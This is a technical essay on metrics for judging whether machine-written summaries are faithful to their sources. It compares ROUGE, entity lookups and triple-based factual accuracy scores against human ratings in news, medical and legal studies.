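On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-2's correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was 0.59 in a study by Fabbri and colleagues and 0.08 in one by Pagnoni and colleagues. The results are compatible because Fabbri and colleagues measured differences between systems, which Pagnoni and colleagues removed to look at single summaries.

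Copying probably accounts for much of ROUGE's success with systems. CNN/Daily Mail references reuse a lot of the article's wording. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) checked 50 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and found that about 17% of the words in the CNN/Daily Mail references did not appear in the article, compared with 39% in XSum. Most systems in SummEval also copied heavily. If a summary and its reference share three consecutive words, those words may well come from the article in both cases, and copied passages are rarely false.

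Fabbri and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their data support it. They computed the average length of the passages each system copied, a measure that doesn't use the reference. Its tau with consistency was 0.65, higher than for ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. The share of new three-word sequences in a summary had a tau of −0.57, so systems that reworded more were usually less consistent. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) offers similar evidence. It compared ROUGE with human ratings for 13 systems on 100 articles and found weak correlations overall, but moderate ones for extractive systems.

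In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, one model's error rate depended heavily on how much it copied. The pointer-generator network, a neural summariser that can either copy a word or generate one, made errors in 26% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where it often copied whole sentences. It made errors in more than 96% of its summaries on XSum, which calls for rewording. ROUGE-3's 0.71 may therefore not carry over to modern language models that write mostly in their own words.

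The SummEval figures are also fragile. All but five systems averaged at least 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so much of the ranking depends on tiny differences. The step from 0.59 to 0.71 comes from about eight pairs of systems changing order. Deutsch and colleagues found very wide confidence intervals for relevance ratings on the same data, and the intervals for consistency are probably wide too.

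ROUGE can also badly misrank particular systems. The simplest system in SummEval, which just takes the first three sentences of the article, scored 4.98 for consistency and 36.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. An abstractive model called Improve-abs scored only 3.27 for consistency but 37.3 on ROUGE-L. The experts also rated Improve-abs lower for coherence, fluency and relevance, so those qualities don't justify its higher ROUGE-L score.

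Human judgements also depend on who is judging. Fabbri and colleagues had crowd workers rate the same summaries as the experts, and the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. One summary was factually accurate but repeated some phrases. The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and took off points for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency. Even the experts agreed reasonably well only after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores.

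The BBC study contains the best argument in ROUGE's favour, because the system with the highest ROUGE was also the most faithful.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Faithful summaries | Faithful or true summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| PtGen | 30.0 | 24.7% | 27.3% |

BertS2S was the only one of the four systems trained on a large body of general text before being trained to summarise. This seems to have improved both its wording and its factual accuracy, and anyone choosing a system by ROUGE would have picked the right one.

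However, the order below first place is exactly reversed. ROUGE-1 orders three of the six pairs correctly and three incorrectly, so tau is zero. The ROUGE differences among the lower three systems were not statistically significant, so a careful researcher would have called them a tie. A large gap in ROUGE may therefore indicate a difference in faithfulness even when a small one doesn't, although four systems are too few to establish this. Maynez and colleagues also had a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, but left it out of the human assessment because of its low automatic scores, so its faithfulness is unknown.

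### Good summaries with low scores

Besides taking points off faithful rewording, ROUGE can penalise a summary for being better than the reference.

In 2020, the experts in SummEval already rated summaries by BART, a neural model from 2019, above the references for all four qualities. BART averaged 4.94 for consistency and the references 4.47. Many of the references contained links or teasers for other articles, which the experts treated as hallucinations. A program that left these out would produce a better summary but match fewer of the reference's words.

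In a more recent medical study, *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen and colleagues asked physicians to compare summaries by language models from 2023 and earlier with summaries by medical experts. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, the physicians found the model's summary as good as the expert's in 45% of cases and better in 36%. The models adapted to the task also hallucinated less often than the experts. BERTScore and MEDCON, a score that compares medical concepts, followed the physicians' views on correctness more closely than ROUGE-L did.

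This evidence is indirect because it shows that readers often prefer a model's summary to the kind of text that gets a perfect ROUGE score, but not how low the preferred summaries scored.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives direct figures, though for question answering, not summarisation. It re-examines programs that try to detect when a language model has given a wrong answer. To grade these detectors, many researchers had labelled an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score against the correct answer was below 0.3. For the study, three people checked 200 answers by Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2024.

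The ROUGE rule caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers it labelled wrong were wrong. These percentages imply that it rejected 167 of the 200 answers, 100 of which were correct. GPT-4o mini, a language model used as a judge, caught the same share of wrong answers while rejecting only 24 correct ones. The researchers deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary answers should be lower.

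Length explains many of the mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is the single word "Paris" and a model replies with a correct sentence of n words that includes it. Precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so the F1 score is 2/(n + 1). At six words the score is 0.29, and the rule rejects the sentence. In the study, every answer longer than about 100 words or word pieces fell below the cutoff, whether it was right or wrong.

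This made some detectors look better than they were. The researchers measured each detector by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guesswork. One detector, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.852 on a set of Google search questions when the researchers used ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong, but 0.584 when they used the language-model judge. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. With answers from another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same detector averaged about 0.72 under both methods.

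The fixed cutoff causes part of the problem. When the researchers used ROUGE to rank answers without a cutoff, it agreed with the judge better than BERTScore and three other metrics did, at 0.88 for one model and 0.83 for the other. A summary and its reference are also usually closer in length than a chatty answer and a one-word fact, so ROUGE probably rejects fewer good summaries than good answers. But a summary longer than its reference will still lose precision, however accurate it is.

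### How often current summaries are unfaithful

Rates from the BBC study no longer describe typical output, and newer figures vary widely with the task and the unit counted. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the rate in Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, which used 12,999 annotated sentences from summaries of medical consultations.

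Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, do worse. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis broke the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Some of those claims may still be true. The task is also harder than summarising one document, because the program has to choose which pages to summarise.

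Error rates per sentence or per claim look much lower than rates per summary. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims has a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. On the same assumption, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence gives a 30-sentence medical note a 36% chance of containing an error. In practice errors probably cluster, which would make both figures lower, but even a model with a low error rate per sentence can produce many documents that need correcting. The BBC rates were for summaries of only one sentence.

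### Why rare errors are hard to study

As errors become rarer, the correlation between any metric and human judgement shrinks, even if the metric is as good as before. Suppose people label each summary faithful or unfaithful, and let p be the share that is unfaithful. Let d be the gap between the metric's average scores for the two groups, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) within each group. The Pearson correlation between the metric and the labels is then

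r = d√(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

The table describes a metric whose gap stays at half a standard deviation. The last column gives roughly how many summaries people would have to label for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

| Unfaithful summaries | Correlation | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 130 |
| 11% | 0.15 | 325 |
| 2% | 0.07 | 1,600 |

The metric separates the two groups equally well in every row. With 100 summaries and an error rate of 2%, only about two summaries would be unfaithful, and a chance score on one of them could reverse the result. So a correlation near zero on a modern model's output is weak evidence against a metric, and a correlation from 2020 can't be compared directly with one from 2026.

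Ratings on a scale have a similar problem. If most systems average between 4.8 and 5.0, the real differences between them may be smaller than the disagreements between raters, which no metric can predict.

Researchers can get around the shortage by inserting errors, as Gabriel and colleagues did, or by selecting summaries that are likely to contain them. But inserted errors may be easier to detect than the ones models make. Gabriel and colleagues found that some metrics fell reliably as the number of inserted errors rose, but not as the number of errors in T5's own summaries rose.

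## What does checking names, dates and numbers against the source catch?

The simplest way to check a summary's facts is to look up each of its names, dates and numbers in the source. This catches many inventions, though not right names in a wrong relation. The check has four steps:

1. A named-entity tagger, a program that finds names and similar expressions, marks each entity in the summary and labels its type, such as person, place or date.
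2. The program normalises the entities, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form.
3. It looks for each entity in the source.
4. It reports the share that it found.

Suppose a program summarises the invented article about the Port Ellery museum as "Port Ellery's museum reopened on Tuesday after €3m repairs, and Ida Holm thanked the mayor, Eva Strand."

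| Entity in the summary | Form in the source | Exact match | Match after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Ellery | Port Ellery | yes | yes |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | yes | yes |
| €3m | 3 million euros | no | yes |
| Ida Holm | Ida Holm | yes | yes |
| Eva Strand | none | no | no |

An exact search finds three of the five entities, for a score of 0.60. Normalising the sum of money raises the score to 0.80, and the only entity still missing is the invented mayor.

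Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, defined three scores of this kind:

- precision against the source = summary entities found in the source ÷ all entities in the summary
- precision against the reference = summary entities found in the reference ÷ all entities in the summary
- recall against the reference = summary entities found in the reference ÷ all entities in the reference

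If the reference is "Ida Holm thanked Per Dahl as Port Ellery's museum reopened", it has three entities, two of which are also in the summary. Precision against the reference is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The day and the cost lower precision even though both are faithful to the source.

Nan and colleagues' version checks only the names of people, organisations, places, buildings, events and national, religious or political groups. It leaves out dates, times and numbers because writers express them in so many ways, so an invented date does not lower the score. The matching rule ignores capitalisation and accepts a name if any part of it, other than a very common word such as "the", occurs in the source. This correctly matches "Barack Obama" with "Obama", but it would also match "Eva Holm" with "Ida Holm" and accept "Nigel Goldsmith", a name that a model invented for the BBC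 article about Zac Goldsmith.

### What the check found in news summaries

Nan and colleagues first applied the source score to human-written reference summaries. In XSum, which uses each BBC article's original opening sentence as the reference, only 79.3% of the entities in the references also appeared in the articles.

They suspected that models learn to invent names from reference summaries that mention entities missing from the source, so they deleted every reference sentence containing such an entity. XSum references have only one sentence, so deleting it removed the whole example. They then trained BART on the original and the filtered data.

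| Collection | Reference entities found in source | Training examples removed | BART's entities found in source | BART's ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 90.5% | 7% | 97.0% → 98.0% | 47.7 → 47.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.4% → 99.9% | 43.7 → 43.4 |
| XSum | 79.3% | 34% | 93.6% → 98.2% | 45.6 → 45.4 |

Before filtering, 6.4% of the entities in BART's XSum summaries did not appear in the source article. One summary, for example, compared coffee drinkers in Italy and the Netherlands with those in the UK, a country the article never mentions. Filtering cut the share of missing entities to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.2 points. Training BART to list the important entities before writing the summary cut the share further, to 1.0%, but lowered ROUGE-1 to 43.4.

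The percentages for BART make it look better than it is, because Nan and colleagues also removed the third of XSum test articles whose references had missing names. To test the check itself, they inspected only ten XSum references by hand, and found no mistakes in tagging or matching. Ten references contain about 21 entities, and a method that got one entity in ten wrong would still have an 11% chance of making no mistakes on that many.

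Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide better support in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. They examined 500 XSum references in which annotators had already marked the hallucinations. Of the references, 35.9% added an entity that the article didn't support, close to the 34% of examples that the filter removed. Unsupported numbers appeared in 18.2% of the references, and Nan and colleagues' check would miss them.

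### Matching different forms of a name

Name matching accepts wrong names if the rule is too loose and rejects correct ones if it is too strict. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) lists 18 ways of writing "United States of America". The paper uses entity linking, in which software assigns each mention to an entry in Wikidata, a free online database of facts, so that all 18 forms get the same identifier.

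Medicine has even more synonyms. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, proposed separate scores for entities, relations and quantities. At first their entity score treated "myocardial infarction", "MI" and "heart attack" as three different entities. In one example it gave 0.272 to a correct summary that used synonyms and 0.298 to a summary with invented conditions. After they mapped each term to a concept in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary, the scores became 0.470 and 0.345. Across 50 medical articles, the mapping raised the score by only 0.007 on average.

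A language model can introduce errors when it does this mapping. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports that models asked to link medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard set of clinical codes, sometimes invent codes. Poor tagging doesn't fully explain the invented codes. An evaluator can catch them by checking the official list, but this check would miss a real code for the wrong condition.

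Katwe and colleagues accept a number in a summary if it equals one in the source after formatting, is within 5% of one, or can be calculated from the source's numbers with simple arithmetic. For example, 2.5 million matches 2,487,000, and a half-year total of $2.5 billion matches quarterly figures of $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. They also convert expressions such as "last Tuesday" into calendar dates. But the 5% tolerance would also accept 102 deaths in place of 100 and, if applied to years, 1961 in place of 1963. The arithmetic rule is risky when an article contains many numbers, because an invented figure might equal the sum or difference of two of them by chance. The financial articles that Katwe and colleagues used contain about eleven numbers on average, which is enough to form 55 pairs.

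### Entities that are absent but true

One BBC article names the head of the European Commission only as "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were right, but neither is in the article.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) checked 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and searched the web for the ones the articles didn't support.

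| Status of the entity | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or impossible to confirm | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 1.9% |

An unsupported addition was therefore about as likely to be true as not. Looking for each entity in the article identified hallucinations with 92.9% accuracy. When the researchers treated every missing entity as false, however, they judged truth correctly only 81.3% of the time. Both figures exclude the last row of the table, which contains the errors a lookup is worst at detecting.

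Cao and colleagues used two language models to separate true additions from false ones. One estimated how likely an entity was given only the rest of the summary, and the other estimated how likely it was given the article as well. An entity that remains unlikely even with the article is probably an invention. A classifier combined both probabilities with the result of the lookup and gave each entity the most common label among the 20 most similar annotated entities. It judged whether entities were true with 91.0% accuracy, but in a test with separate categories for true and false additions, it caught only 56% of the false ones. On the XSum summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues collected, its correlation with human judgements was 0.18, only slightly above ROUGE-L's 0.16.

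Dong and colleagues looked for the missing background facts in Wikidata. In XSum's reference summaries, 59.9% of the locations were not in the article, and Wikidata directly linked 31.6% of those to something that was. For example, one article is about a fire at a company in Wimblington. The journalist's summary gives the county as Cambridgeshire, which Wikidata links to Wimblington, whereas a model had written "Oxfordshire".

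The 59.9% is much higher than the fifth of entities that Nan and colleagues found missing. Different taggers and matching rules probably explain much of the gap, since Nan and colleagues count a single shared word as a match, while Dong and colleagues require the same Wikidata entry.

Longer chains of links added almost no coverage. The articles and one link together covered 59.8% of the reference locations, and three links raised that to 60.3%. Adding a second link increased the number of facts to search per article from 790 to 5,365. With so many facts, a link is also weak evidence, because it shows only that a place has some connection with the article, not that the fire happened there. Wikidata also has gaps, and its current entries may not fit an old article.

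Dong and colleagues then used Wikidata facts to correct a model's summaries. Among locations that appeared in the summaries but not in the article, the share that matched the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4%. For organisations, the share fell from 66.8% to 50.1%.

### Should a summary add true facts?

*AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical notes, takes the strict view. Its prompt for detecting hallucinations makes the note the only source of truth and forbids the model to rely on medical knowledge or plausible inference. A reader can therefore trace everything in the summary to the note. A summariser's background knowledge may also be out of date. For example, a summariser that had memorised Juncker's title would be wrong about any article written after he left office in 2019.

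Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can help readers understand a summary. For example, a reader who has never heard of Wimblington learns more from "Cambridgeshire".

Additions are easier to justify in medicine, where doctors expect a note to interpret what the patient said. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by a team at the company Augnito, evaluated notes that a language model wrote from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. A language-model judge that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the notes' claims as hallucinations. A second judge, which accepted synonyms and reasonable medical inferences and could consult reference material, flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

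Some of the difference is only in naming. Glucophage is a brand of metformin, so a note that replaces one with the other adds no new information. Other cases are real inferences, such as writing "likely peptic ulcer disease" for a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids. The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two raters can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims, and the second judge's instructions were to use "hallucinated" only as a last resort.

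Medical raters differ on what counts as an error. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined summaries of calls about heart-attack patients. One summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The call had mentioned cirrhosis and an altered mental state but not the diagnosis, so the raters called it a hallucination, though they didn't report such inferences as inaccurate.

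Katwe and colleagues' formula rewards entities that are in the summary and the reference but not in the source, which they call "positive hallucinations". A summary scores 0.505 if all its entities are of this kind and match the reference exactly, but 0.503 if the source, reference and summary all contain exactly the same entities. The formula therefore rewards a summary for repeating anything the reference's writer added, true or false. It also can't give a score above 0.64, yet one of the paper's examples has an entity score of 0.92, so the paper's results need some caution.

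Evaluations would be clearer if they reported additions and errors separately. An evaluator can list the entities that the source lacks and check them against a trusted record. "Cambridgeshire" and "Oxfordshire" would then both count as additions, but only "Oxfordshire" would count as false. For medical and legal records, counting every addition, true or false, seems the better default. Newer models probably add fewer falsehoods than BART did, but a reader still can't tell from the summary which additions are true.

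### How the check compares with other metrics

Fischer, Remus and Biemann (2022), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries*, compared an entity check with six other ways of scoring a summary against its source. The check matches each entity in the summary to the most similar source entity of the same type, then averages the similarities. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of individual summaries, using the annotations by Maynez and colleagues for XSum and the SummEval ratings for CNN/Daily Mail.

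| Metric | What it compares | XSum | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | meanings of words | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Entailment | whether the source implies each sentence | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Sentence similarity | each sentence with its closest match | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Semantic roles | phrases for who, what, when and where | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Entity check | names, dates and numbers | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | answers drawn from each text | 0.26 | 0.13 |
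| Open information extraction | triples | 0.19 | 0.10 |

ROUGE-1's correlation on the same XSum summaries was 0.20, so looking up entities was only a little better than counting words shared with a reference.

The entity check did worse in a second test, with 373 source sentences that each had one correct and one incorrect summary. It scored the correct summary higher in only 29.5% of cases, while the entailment model did so in 88.5%. The entity check fell below the 50% expected by chance because Fischer and colleagues counted ties as failures. In almost every example they looked at, all the entities in both summaries were in the source, so a lookup couldn't distinguish the correct summary from the incorrect one.

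Fischer and colleagues also examined 100 XSum summaries on which the entity check and the human raters disagreed, half scored too high and half too low. In 50% of the overrated summaries, the tagger found no entities, so the score defaulted to 100%. In 61% of the underrated ones, it missed an important entity in the summary or the source. In 24%, the same entity appeared in different forms, such as "Myles Anderson" and "Anderson". Taggers rely on capital letters, and these summaries were all in lower case, so the check might do better on normal text.

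Results were also poor in a newer test, where the entity score that Katwe and colleagues proposed had a correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings of 0.15 for whole systems and 0.06 for single summaries. The score rewards unsupported entities, which may partly explain the low correlations. SummEval's narrow range of ratings may also contribute, since 81.6% of the summaries have the top score for consistency.

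A high entity score becomes less informative when developers aim for it. Chen and colleagues corrected BART's summaries by replacing entities missing from the source with entities of the same type from the source, and used a trained model to pick the best version. Human judges assessed 95 of the changed summaries. The share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, and the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. But intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%, and a lookup would miss most of the wrong names and numbers that caused them, because those names and numbers appear in the source. One replacement changed Helmut Kohl's age at death from 87, which was true but not in the article, to 39.

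### Court judgments and medical records

Entity checks suit documents in which an exact name or number matters. *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement* (2023) used two scores to check summaries of Indian court judgments. NEPrec is the share of a summary's named entities that also occur in the judgment, and NumPrec is the same for numbers, including dates, sections of Acts, sums of money and prison terms. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (2024) also reports both, and *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies NEPrec to English summaries of Indian judgments. All three papers warn that NEPrec depends on the entity tagger, and Indian legal documents are hard to tag.

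Invented citations are a particular danger in law. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025), reviewers reported that many machine-written summaries cited judgments or legal literature that don't exist. Checking citations against the original judgment would flag these. The paper acknowledges that it would also flag a correct citation of a related case that the judgment doesn't mention, so a legal evaluator also needs a database of real cases.

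Some medical systems check values and dates as well as names. The system in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks each summary into statements with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, and compares them with the patient's electronic record. This can catch a real test result given the wrong date. Experts judged 97 of 104 generated summaries to be clinically consistent. Common errors included missing times and entities with the wrong boundaries.

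*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on removing blood clots from stroke patients' arteries, found hallucination rates of 23–25% across four models. One model described arteries that the report never mentioned, which a simple lookup against the source would catch if its tagger recognized artery names. But 44.7% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for a blood vessel. A lookup would miss these errors when the report mentions both sides, because "left" and "right" would both be in the source.

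## How do metrics compare the relations between entities?

The sentence "Per Dahl, the director, thanked Ida Holm" passes an entity check, because both names are in the museum article. It still gets the director wrong and reverses the thanks. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, calls this a relation-level error: the entities exist in the source, but the relation between them does not. To catch such an error, a metric has to compare whole triples, usually in four steps:

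1. Extract triples from the summary and from the text to compare it with.
2. Normalise them, so that each entity and each relation has one standard form.
3. Look for each summary triple in the other set.
4. Report the share that matched.

The sentence about Dahl scores 0 out of 2, because neither of its triples is in the source graph.

The last two steps are simple, but the first two are harder because software can write the same fact as a triple in many ways. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), another survey, divides extraction methods by how they handle this variation. Open extraction takes the relation from the words between the subject and the object, while fixed-schema extraction chooses it from a predefined list.

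### A formula for factual accuracy

Goodrich, Rao and colleagues developed an influential early metric of this kind at Google, described in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text* (2019). They illustrate the need for it with a program that writes the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. The program gave the actor Peter Duryea a birth date in 1907, but he was born in 1939, and it was his father who was born in 1907.

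Their metric compares the summary with a reference summary, not with the source. Let F<sub>G</sub> be the triples from the generated summary and F<sub>T</sub> the triples from the reference. The metric first discards every triple whose subject and relation don't occur together in the other set, which leaves F<sub>G′</sub> and F<sub>T′</sub>. Then

factual accuracy = |F<sub>T′</sub> ∩ F<sub>G′</sub>| ÷ |F<sub>G′</sub>|

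where the bars mean "the number of triples in". In words, it is the share of the remaining summary triples that also have the right object. If the reference has Brad Pitt born in 1963 and the summary has 1961, factual accuracy is 0, while ROUGE-1 is 0.83.

The discarding step matters a great deal. Suppose a reference reads "Ida Holm, a curator, was born in Port Ellery in 1961", and a summary yields these four triples:

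| Summary triple | Reference triple with the same subject and relation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (Ida Holm, year of birth, 1961) | (Ida Holm, year of birth, 1961) | correct |
| (Ida Holm, place of birth, Oslo) | (Ida Holm, place of birth, Port Ellery) | wrong |
| (Ida Holm, educated at, Harvard) | none | ignored |
| (Ida Holm, spouse, Per Dahl) | none | ignored |

The score is 1/2. If the program corrected the birthplace but kept the invented degree and marriage, the score would rise to 2/2. An invented fact does not lower the score if the reference has no fact of the same type about the same subject.

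Goodrich and colleagues use this filter because their software has no outside knowledge and can judge only claims that the reference confirms or contradicts. The filter also keeps the metric from penalizing true details that the reference leaves out. But it makes the metric miss most extrinsic hallucinations, the most common kind in the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied.

The filter can also reject true facts. Many relations allow several correct objects. For example, a film can have several cast members, and a person can have two occupations. If the reference lists someone as an actor and the summary lists the same person as a producer, the formula treats the summary's triple as a contradiction.

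### Open extraction and fixed relation types

Open extraction needs no list of relations, so in principle it can handle any fact, but its results are hard for a program to compare. It produces (Person, born in, town) from "Person was born in that town" and (Town, is the birthplace of, Person) from "That town is the birthplace of Person". The sentences mean the same thing, but the triples don't match because their relations differ and their subjects and objects are swapped.

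Open extraction can also produce many garbled or redundant triples. Goodrich and colleagues ran several extractors on a short biography of Christopher Simon, an Australian actor and producer. They print more than 30 of the open triples, including (Rent, To Room is, Delivery), which mangles two film titles. Several others nearly repeat one another, such as "Simon is producer of such films" and "Simon is producer of films". None of the printed triples gives Simon's birth date, nationality or birthplace. A score that counts triples could therefore give more weight to one repeated phrase than to a wrong date.

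Some sentences don't yield a full triple. In their 2017 paper on made-up facts, Cao and colleagues found that open extraction often returned only a subject and a verb, or a verb and an object.

With a fixed schema, both sentences about the birthplace become (Person, place of birth, town). Goodrich and colleagues took their relations from Wikidata and tried four ways of finding them:

- The relation classifier looks at each pair of entities in a sentence and chooses the relation between them.
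- The binary classifier decides only whether the two entities are related at all.
- The end-to-end model reads the whole text, along with the name of its main subject, and writes out a list of triples.
- The reduced end-to-end model does the same after software has removed sentences with no entities.

From the biography of Simon, the end-to-end model extracted four triples, for birth date, nationality, birthplace and occupation. All four are correct, but they leave out every film, play and television role in the text. A summary containing an invented film for Simon would therefore probably not score any lower.

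### Training data from Wikipedia and Wikidata

Training these models required millions of sentences labelled with the facts they express, so Goodrich and colleagues automated the labelling. They took the topic of each Wikipedia article as the subject and every other entity in the article as a possible object. If Wikidata contained a relation between the two, they labelled the pair with that relation, and otherwise with "no relation". This gave 2.9 million positive and 34 million negative examples for the classifiers.

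The method, called distant supervision, makes two kinds of mistake. A sentence may mention a person and their birthplace without saying that the person was born there. A sentence may also state a fact that is missing from Wikidata.

The second kind made the models look worse than they were. By the automatic labels, only about 72% of the end-to-end model's triples were correct. But two people checked the triples labeled wrong in 30 articles and found that the text supported 77.8% of them. If those articles are typical, the model's real precision was about 94%. The same correction raises the relation classifier's precision from 63% to about 80%.

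Missed facts are the bigger problem. The end-to-end model found only 56% of the facts in the automatic labels, or 61% in the reduced version. The metric also checks some relations much better than others, since the model's F1 was 0.96 for dates of birth but only 0.58 for occupations and 0.54 for cast members.

### A test with swapped facts

Goodrich and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected errors by swapping dates, places and people within the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Their example swaps Barack Obama's birthday with his wedding date, and Honolulu with Chicago. Every name and date is still in the text, so a check of entities alone would find no errors.

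| Metric | Score for the corrupted text |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 97.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 96.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 94.1 |
| Open extraction | 87.3 |
| End-to-end model | 65.4 |
| Relation classifier | 59.3 |
| Reduced end-to-end model | 57.1 |
| Binary classifier | 46.8 |
| Expected accuracy | 31.0 |

ROUGE hardly reacts, and open extraction does only a little better. All four trained models give much lower scores, though still well above 31.

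However, the 31% is ambiguous. The paper defines it as corrupted facts divided by all facts, which is an error rate rather than an accuracy. If the researchers calculated it that way, 69% of the facts were still correct, and the end-to-end model's score of 65.4 is within 4 points of the true value. The binary classifier's score, which is the closest to 31, would then be 22 points too low. ROUGE's score is much too high whether the 31% is an error rate or an accuracy.

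### A test against human ratings

Goodrich and colleagues also had four people rate the factual accuracy of real machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. Thirty summaries covered articles about actors, whose typical facts the models extract well, and 30 covered articles from all of Wikipedia. The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings. A 2021 revision of the paper left these correlations unchanged.

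| Metric | Actors | All topics |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced end-to-end model | 0.668 | 0.453 |
| End-to-end model | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.634 | 0.339 |
| Binary classifier | 0.596 | 0.200 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| Relation classifier | 0.523 | 0.250 |
| Open extraction | 0.258 | 0.128 |

The best model's correlation is higher than ROUGE-2's by 0.029 on actors (0.668 versus 0.639) and by 0.018 on the full set of topics. With 30 summaries, the 95% confidence intervals for the two actor correlations are roughly 0.40 to 0.83 and 0.36 to 0.81, so the test can't show that the model is better. Confirming so small a gap would probably take more than a thousand rated summaries. This model was also the best of four versions, and the other three all did worse than ROUGE-2 on the full set of topics.

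Open extraction's poor result across all topics could be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for its poor result on actors, where the gap is about 0.4.

ROUGE does much better here than in the BBC study, where ROUGE-1's correlation with faithfulness was 0.20. This is probably because the raters compared each summary with the reference, as ROUGE does, instead of with a source. They also ignored any claim that the reference neither supported nor contradicted, as the formula does, so their ratings can't show how much the metric loses by ignoring invented claims.

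Open extraction has also performed poorly in other studies. Maynez and colleagues tried it on one-sentence BBC summaries and concluded that it was unsuitable, because every system scored poorly and none differed significantly from the others. A single sentence yields few triples, so one failed match can change its score completely. When Fischer and colleagues compared seven metrics, open extraction had the lowest correlation with human ratings on both collections.

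### Counting the facts that match nothing

It is possible to compare triples with the source and keep count of the ones that the filter throws away. Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, sorted each summary triple into one of three groups:

- A correct hit (C) is also in the article.
- A wrong hit (W) is not in the article, but the article has a triple with the same relation and either the same subject or the same object.
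- A miss (M) is any other triple.

They then calculated two versions of what they call the relation matching rate. The first is C ÷ (C + W), which ignores misses, much as Goodrich and colleagues' filter does. The second is C ÷ (C + W + M), which counts misses as errors.

The table compares three systems on CNN/Daily Mail articles. UniLM is a model pretrained on a large body of text. FASum is Zhu and colleagues' summariser, which uses a graph of the article's facts, and Seq2Seq is FASum without the graph. Crowd workers rated the systems' summaries of 100 articles for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 3.

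| System | ROUGE-1 | Ignoring misses | Counting misses | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM | 43.3 | 60.0 | 39.6 | 2.65 |
| Seq2Seq | 41.0 | 53.8 | 32.2 | 2.59 |
| FASum | 40.5 | 65.0 | 46.0 | 2.74 |

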